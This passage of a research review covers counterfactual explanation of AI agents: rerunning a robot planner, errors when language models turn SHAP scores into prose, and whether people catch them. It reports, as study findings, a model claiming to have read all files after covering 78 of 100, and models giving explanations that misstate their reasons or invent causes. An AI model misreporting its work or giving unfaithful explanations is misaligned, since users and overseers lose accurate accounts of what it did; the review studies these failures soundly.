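*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten models could edit film reviews and pairs of sentences so that the models' own classifications would change. Larger models succeeded more often, and each doubling in size raised the success rate by about 12 percentage points. This is limited evidence of self-knowledge, because changing "terrible" to "great" would alter almost any model's classification of a review. When the models had to identify their reasons before editing, their edits became smaller and closer to what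 people considered relevant, but often changed the classification less reliably.

These studies used older models. Mayne and colleagues (2026) studied 18 newer ones and found that a model's own explanations helped others predict its behaviour more than explanations written by an outside model, even a stronger one. However, some explanations stated rules the model did not follow. For example, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a self-driving car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to go straight, explaining that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

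Each model answered each version only once, so GPT-5.2's change of answer may be partly due to chance. Running both versions many times would show whether it was. Training can make a model better at predicting its own behaviour, as it did with Qwen3-8B.

### Rerunning the agent

To find out what a language-model planner would have done with a 15-minute deadline, an engineer can restore its full prompt from just before the decision, change the deadline and run it again. This measures the planner's behaviour directly, so it doesn't matter whether the planner can predict itself. The engineer should run the altered version many times and also rerun the original, which had a 10-minute deadline.

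If the planner chooses corridor B in 19 of 20 runs with the original deadline and in 4 of 20 with the longer one, the deadline clearly matters. If the figures are 12 and 11, the deadline has little or no visible effect, and the planner had roughly an even chance of choosing corridor B on the actual trip. An engineer who ran only the altered version and got corridor A might wrongly conclude that the deadline had made the difference.

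Twenty runs give only a rough estimate. If the planner chooses corridor A in 16 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate runs from about 58% to 92%. With 160 out of 200, the interval narrows to between 74% and 85%. Rare behaviour is easy to miss, because an action the planner takes 10% of the time has a 12% chance of not appearing in 20 runs.

OverclaimBench shows how much runs can differ. In one run of the same review task, Claude Fable 5 covered all 100 files. In another it covered 85 and admitted the gap, and in a third it covered 78 and claimed to have read them all. Smyth and colleagues note that the software programmers use to run such models offers no way to fix the random choices, so nobody can replay a run exactly. The engineer can therefore report how often the planner would choose corridor A with a longer deadline, but not what it would have done in a particular run.

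The model's hosting and software also have to be the same. Smyth and colleagues ran the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Flash through two hosting companies, and it missed 61% of the planted defects with one and 42% with the other. They also cite a user's report that one version of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding software, instructed Claude Opus 5 not to use subagents unless the user asked. Opus 5 reported 96% of the planted defects when the researchers required it to use subagents and 70% when they prohibited them. A software update that added or removed such an instruction could change the answer to a what-if question, even if the model stayed the same.

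Tools also complicate a rerun once it departs from the original. The engineer can give the agent the recorded results of its earlier commands, but the log has no result for a command the agent didn't issue the first time. Running that command requires a copy of the files and systems as they were at the time or, for a robot, a simulator.

An engineer who reruns the agent on an altered case also has to decide how much of its history to restore. Leaving the agent's original answer in the prompt could bias the new one, which is why Mayne and colleagues tested each altered case in a new conversation. But an agent partway through a long task may have based its decision on an earlier note or user instruction, so an empty history would test a different situation. The best approach is to keep the history up to the decision and remove the rest.

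Part of that history may no longer exist. In the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, only 11.5% of the logs contained any separate reasoning text, and its median length was 40 characters, so it was probably a summary. If the original reasoning influenced later actions, a rerun without it may go differently. The engineer can partly check for this by rerunning the unaltered version. If the agent rarely repeats its original action, either part of the history is missing or the action was unlikely even with the full history, and the engineer may not be able to tell which.

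## Whether errors enter in the wording, and whether people notice

Suppose an engineer reruns the delivery planner with a 15-minute deadline, and it chooses corridor A in 16 of 20 runs. A language model then has to explain this correct result to the user. If the model writes "The robot would have taken corridor A", it leaves out the other four runs. If it adds that the planner otherwise avoids corridor A because of blockages, it gives a reason the runs did not test. Both statements read well, so the user is unlikely to question them.

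Researchers have mostly measured such errors in explanations of predictive models, not agents. In a typical test, a language model turns SHAP scores into prose. An agent's explainer also puts computed results into words, so the same kinds of error should occur, though perhaps at different rates.

### When the scores are right and the text is wrong

In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) had five language models explain unfavourable decisions about 400 people, such as refusing a loan or a promotion. For each person, the prompt listed the three inputs with the largest SHAP scores and whether each had counted for or against that person. Another language model then extracted the stated values, directions and order of importance from each explanation, and the researchers compared these with the prompt. They checked 100 extractions by hand and found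 94 entirely correct.

| Model | Values right | Directions right | Order right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 reversed the direction of only 1.4% of inputs. Since each explanation covered three inputs, at most about 4% of its explanations contained a reversal. GPT-4o-mini made almost nine reversals for every ten explanations. None of the five models was among the strongest of late 2026, which may do better. However, a robot that runs its language model on board may need a small one.

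In 86% of the reversals, the model presented something that had counted in the person's favour as a reason for the bad result. For example, the promotion program always counted one to five years of work experience in a person's favour, but GPT-4o-mini described it as a drawback in 37 of 39 cases, on the grounds that longer experience "correlates with stability and commitment". Women in the dataset were more likely than men to have one to five years of experience, which contributed to a gap in accuracy. GPT-4o-mini gave the right direction for the most important input in 37% of explanations for women and 70% of those for men.

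Some models invented reasons when the scores provided none. For a third of the students whom a program had assigned to remedial classes, all three main inputs pointed towards passing. Two of the models described these strengths as risks, telling students who had never failed a class that they had "faced challenges in the past". Some explanations also gave a student's poor health as a reason, although the prompt stated that the program had not used health.

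In these cases, the language models replaced a surprising result with a more plausible one. Similarly, if tests showed that rubble made a rescue robot more likely to enter a room, a language model might still write that rubble made it less likely to enter.

### One loan application

*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (Pratama and Tseng, 2026) describes a case in which nearly everything went wrong. A 34-year-old who earned $92,000 a year asked to borrow the same amount for a business venture, and a program estimated a 94% chance of default. The researchers combined SHAP with a similar method, LIME, to score each factor. A positive score means the factor raised the estimated risk.

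| Factor | Score | Effect according to the score | Effect according to the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the loan | +0.3297 | Raised the risk | Not mentioned |
| Business venture | −0.0720 | Lowered the risk | Raised the risk |
| Income | −0.0569 | Lowered the risk | Raised the risk |
| Age | −0.0092 | Lowered the risk | Raised the risk |

The language model wrote that the risk was high "due to their age, income, and home ownership status". Only the last reason was correct, since the applicant rented and this had raised the estimate. An applicant who relied on the explanation would not learn that the size of the loan had counted most against them, and might apply for the same amount elsewhere.

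The prompt gave the model the main factors with their signed scores and told it how to describe them. The model also always chose the most probable next token, which made its output repeatable but did not ensure that it was correct. Pratama and Tseng suggest that the model relied on general assumptions about lending, such as that ventures are risky. Such assumptions are a poor guide to this program because income raised the estimated risk for about half of applicants and lowered it for the other half.

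This is a single case involving a model with only 2.7 billion parameters, so it doesn't show how often such failures occur. Even accurate wording would not have guaranteed a faithful explanation, because scores of this kind can misrepresent a decision.

### Lost conditions and added causes

In *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI*, Feustel, Rach and colleagues (2025) took 20 questions from real conversations about loan and diabetes predictions. Each question had an answer from a template, and they prompted a GPT model to write a new answer using only the same information. Nine experts and 11 laypeople rated both answers, though not everyone rated every question. The table shows their average ratings for factual correctness on a scale of 1 to 5.

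| Kind of explanation | Experts: template → language model | Laypeople: template → language model |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for each input (SHAP) | 4.55 → 2.35 | 3.91 → 3.29 |
| What would change the result | 4.49 → 3.68 | 3.17 → 3.77 |
| Similar cases | 4.60 → 4.20 | 3.17 → 3.80 |
| Background knowledge | 4.52 → 4.60 | 4.09 → 4.29 |
| All | 4.54 → 3.82 | 3.59 → 3.79 |

The language model did well with background knowledge, which the prompt already supplied as text. It did worst with the SHAP scores because it sometimes got their direction wrong. The original system had flipped its bar chart to make it easier for users to read, and although the prompt explained this, the model sometimes still interpreted the scores in the usual direction.

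In answers about what would change the result, the model sometimes dropped a necessary condition. For the delivery robot, this would mean shortening "With a 15-minute deadline and no blockage, it takes corridor A" to "With a 15-minute deadline, it takes corridor A." *Explaining decisions one conversation at a time* (Cano Cordoba, 2026) lists oversimplification, hallucination and conflict avoidance among the main risks of using language models as explainers.

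Experts rated the language model's answers as significantly less correct overall than the template answers, while laypeople rated the two about the same. Both groups found the language model's answers more coherent, plausible and useful. Laypeople preferred the language model's answers even for the SHAP questions, where those answers were least accurate.

However, the correctness ratings are weak evidence. There were only five questions of each kind, and the raters barely agreed with one another. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement was 0.02 among experts and 0.04 among laypeople. People apparently found it hard to judge whether a short answer matched the data, even with the data in front of them.

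A language model can also describe a correlation as a cause. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) warns that if LIME marks age as important in a loan decision, this indicates only a possible statistical association. Some prompts encourage causal claims. Tekkesinoglu and Kunze (2024), in *From Feature Importance to Natural Language Explanations Using LLMs with RAG*, built an assistant that explains how a program classifies driving scenes, and told it to "identify key causal connections". They had calculated importance by removing objects from the scene and observing how the program's output changed, which gave some basis for causal claims about the program. If the assistant were instead explaining a decision tree fitted to a robot's recorded behaviour, the same instruction would encourage causal claims that the evidence can't support.

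According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), a careful answer should include an admission that the evidence doesn't establish a cause, the specific reasons why not, and a way to find out. For a robot that turned back in a busy corridor, the answer might be: "It usually turns back when the corridor is busy, but its battery also tends to be low at that time of day. Running it with a full battery would help show which of these matters." This answer is longer than "It turned back because the corridor was busy", but the recordings support it.

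### Preventing and catching wrong sentences

Templates are the most reliable way to avoid these errors, because a designer can check each one in advance. They did about as well as a language model in the afternoon-planning study. But someone has to write a template for every kind of result, and a template can't adapt to an unexpected follow-up. The experts in Feustel and colleagues' study rated the templates 2.9 out of 5 for usefulness and the language model 4.2. Some of the templates were quite technical, so better ones might have narrowed the gap.

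Restricted wording gives the language model a little more freedom. *FOL-Proof* (2026) includes a prompt for translating one logical formula into one English sentence. The model must keep every "not", every "all" or "some", and the direction of every "if", and it must not correct the formula or add knowledge. This works for stating a single result but not for summarising 200 conflicts or adapting the answer to a beginner. The model may also fail to follow the instructions, as Pratama and Tseng's example suggests.

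A third option is to let the model write freely and check the text afterwards. Pratama and Tseng propose three checks:

- Every factor in the text was among those supplied.
- Each factor has the right direction.
- The text mentions the most important factor.

One system replaces the generated text with a template if the text fails any of its checks. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes a system that extracts the order, directions and values from the text, compares them with the SHAP table and gives the writer specific corrections.

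Pratama and Tseng say that their checks need no further language model, but a simple program could easily misread the direction of an effect in free prose. Van den Bulck and colleagues used a language model for this, and it made a mistake in 6 of 100 explanations. These checks also cover only the kinds of claim the designer has listed. For some employees, GPT-4o-mini wrote that a lack of outside job offers "might suggest a lack of confidence" in their current role. These employees did have outside offers, so a check of values could catch that error, but it could not catch the speculation about confidence. The designer therefore has to prohibit claims outside the list or accept that some will go unchecked.

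Translating the sentence back can catch more subtle errors in logic. Suppose a program has established that

corridor A is blocked → the robot takes corridor B,

and the language model writes, "The robot takes corridor B only if corridor A is blocked." A second model that hasn't seen the original translates this sentence as

the robot takes corridor B → corridor A is blocked.

A solver then looks for a case in which one formula is true and the other false. It finds one in which corridor A is clear but the robot takes corridor B, as it might with a tight deadline. Only the first formula allows this, so the system rejects the sentence. Without this check, a user who saw the robot in corridor B might wrongly conclude that corridor A was blocked.

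Researchers have mostly used this method to check translations from ordinary language into formulas or program specifications. In *claimcheck* (Amster and Baker, 2026), one model translates a specification into English without seeing the original requirement, and another judges whether the translation and the requirement express the same guarantee. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) turned Texas traffic and wildlife laws into formulas, translated the formulas into English and back, and used a formal tool to compare the original formulas with the new ones. Rules that failed the comparison showed 1.4 to 2.5 times as much drift in meaning as rules that passed.

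Passing is useful evidence that the first translation was right, but *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) notes that translating back is not always reliable. The second model might, for example, infer the intended meaning of a faulty sentence and restore the original formula. The method also works only for results that can be written as formulas, and it may reject a loose paraphrase that no reader would misunderstand.

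Showing the evidence beside the text does not limit what the language model can write. Tekkesinoglu and Kunze store the probabilities and importance scores behind each answer in a table. A robot's explainer could similarly show "Corridor A: 16 runs. Corridor B: 4 runs" below its answer. The figures would be right even if the sentence was wrong, but the user would have to read and understand them. Feustel and colleagues suggest that phrases such as "as you can see in the graph" helped laypeople connect the template answers to the chart, which the language model's answers did not refer to.

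### Whether people catch the errors

A wrong explanation does less harm if the user notices the error. There is little direct evidence on whether people notice errors in explanations of agents' behaviour, though participants in the rescue-robot study could not reliably tell which explanations contained false statements. Most experiments instead measure whether people notice that an AI's advice or answer is wrong when it comes with an explanation.

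*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) reports an experiment in which 306 people judged ten loan applications. Participants made each decision alone, then could change it after seeing advice from a program that was right 70% of the time. One group saw no explanations, a second used a dashboard with five explanation tools, and three others used the same tools through a chat. Two of the chats offered fixed options, and one of these two also related the explanations to the user's own reasons. The third chat used GPT-4 to answer free-form questions.

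The table shows what people did when they disagreed with the program and one of the two was right. Both middle columns run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Explanations | Kept their own right answer | Switched to the program's right answer | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | 0.35 | 62% |
| Dashboard | 0.29 | 0.50 | 65% |
| Chat with fixed options | 0.23 | 0.60 | 67% |
| Chat using the person's own reasons | 0.26 | 0.52 | 64% |
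| Chat with GPT-4 | 0.11 | 0.48 | 63% |

People given any explanation were more likely to follow the program, including when it was wrong, so their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. The GPT-4 group was the worst at sticking to right answers, significantly worse than the dashboard group. It was also the worst at identifying which features had mattered most to the program, despite spending 62 minutes on the study, compared with 34 for the dashboard group. He et al. suggest that explanations led people to overestimate how well they understood the program.

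The researchers added the GPT-4 group later, outside their registered plan, so the comparison needs repeating. The experiment also can't show whether GPT-4's wording misled people or its fluency persuaded them. The dashboard results are a reason for caution about relying on displayed evidence, because dashboard users could see the tools' output directly and still followed bad advice more often than people without explanations.

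Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, separated the effect of an explanation from that of the answer. In their first study, 27 students solved visual puzzles by inferring the missing picture in a pattern. They were shown an AI's answer and also an explanation, which was either text or a heatmap of the important areas. They were right 37.0% of the time alone, 49.8% after seeing the answer and 48.8% after also seeing the explanation, but their confidence rose only after the explanation.

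In the second study, 100 people solved ten such puzzles, and the AI's answers to four of them were wrong. Cohen and colleagues counted an error as caught only if the participant rejected the AI's answer and found the right one. People who saw a language model's explanation caught 16.2% of the errors, while those who saw the AI's probability for each option caught 37.5%. However, each group had only 20 people, and the differences across the four groups with AI support were not statistically significant (p = 0.055). The explanations came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the probabilities from a specialised puzzle-solving network, so the two groups differed in which AI they used as well as in what they were shown.

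The pattern reversed for written logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Among 80 participants, those who read ChatGPT-5's explanations caught 47.5% of its errors, compared with 36.2% for those who read human experts' explanations, 35.0% for those shown probabilities and 27.5% for those shown only the answer. The ChatGPT-5 explanation group's overall accuracy was 72.5%, well above the AI's 60%, and no other group was more accurate than the AI. The paper reports identical test statistics for errors caught and overall accuracy, so one may have been copied by mistake, but the advantage in accuracy is large.

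One possible reason is that readers can compare an argument about a written passage with the passage itself, but they have to translate a verbal account of a visual puzzle back into shapes. The AI's probabilities were also less useful for the logic questions, because ChatGPT-5 was often very confident in its wrong answers. Cohen and colleagues caution that the two studies used different models, explanations and tasks, so they can't tell which difference mattered.

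### Explanations that readers can check

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, deliberately made the answers difficult to check. They gave high-school graduates problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam, along with answers from DeepSeek-R1, half of which were wrong. Each of the five groups had 25 people, and each person judged eight answers. The percentages of wrong answers rejected are calculated from the study's accuracy figures.

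| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 47% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 42% |
| Reasoning trace | 76% | 45% |
| Summary of the trace | 65% | 48% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 53% |

A one-sided argument or a full trace made people more likely to accept answers, whether right or wrong. Only arguments on both sides clearly led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so even the gap between 42% and 53% could be due to chance. Still, a robot's explainer could easily adopt the idea by stating the main evidence for and against its explanation.

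*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) also found that explanations increased people's reliance on both right and wrong answers. Links to sources and visible inconsistencies in the explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers. Warnings may help too. In *Show Me How* (2025), people who knew about the weaknesses of language models were more cautious with a chatbot's advice than novices were, though the study did not measure over-reliance directly.

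A well-written explanation does not necessarily help readers judge errors. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) used two language models as stand-ins for readers of energy forecasts. When these models already had the SHAP scores and the forecasting program's past accuracy, a well-written explanation did not help them judge the size of the program's errors. In another test, explanations made them less likely to flag forecasts based on abnormal data. People may react differently, but the second result suggests that a fluent explanation can make an abnormal case look normal.

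*Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) distinguishes between an explanation that helps people predict what a model will do and one that helps them judge whether a particular answer is correct. For an agent, checking a fact in the explanation also differs from checking that this fact was the reason for the action. If the explanation is that the delivery robot avoided corridor A because of a blockage, an employee can walk over and see whether the corridor is blocked. To let the employee check the reason as well, the designer could add a button for rerunning the planner without the blockage beside the explanation.
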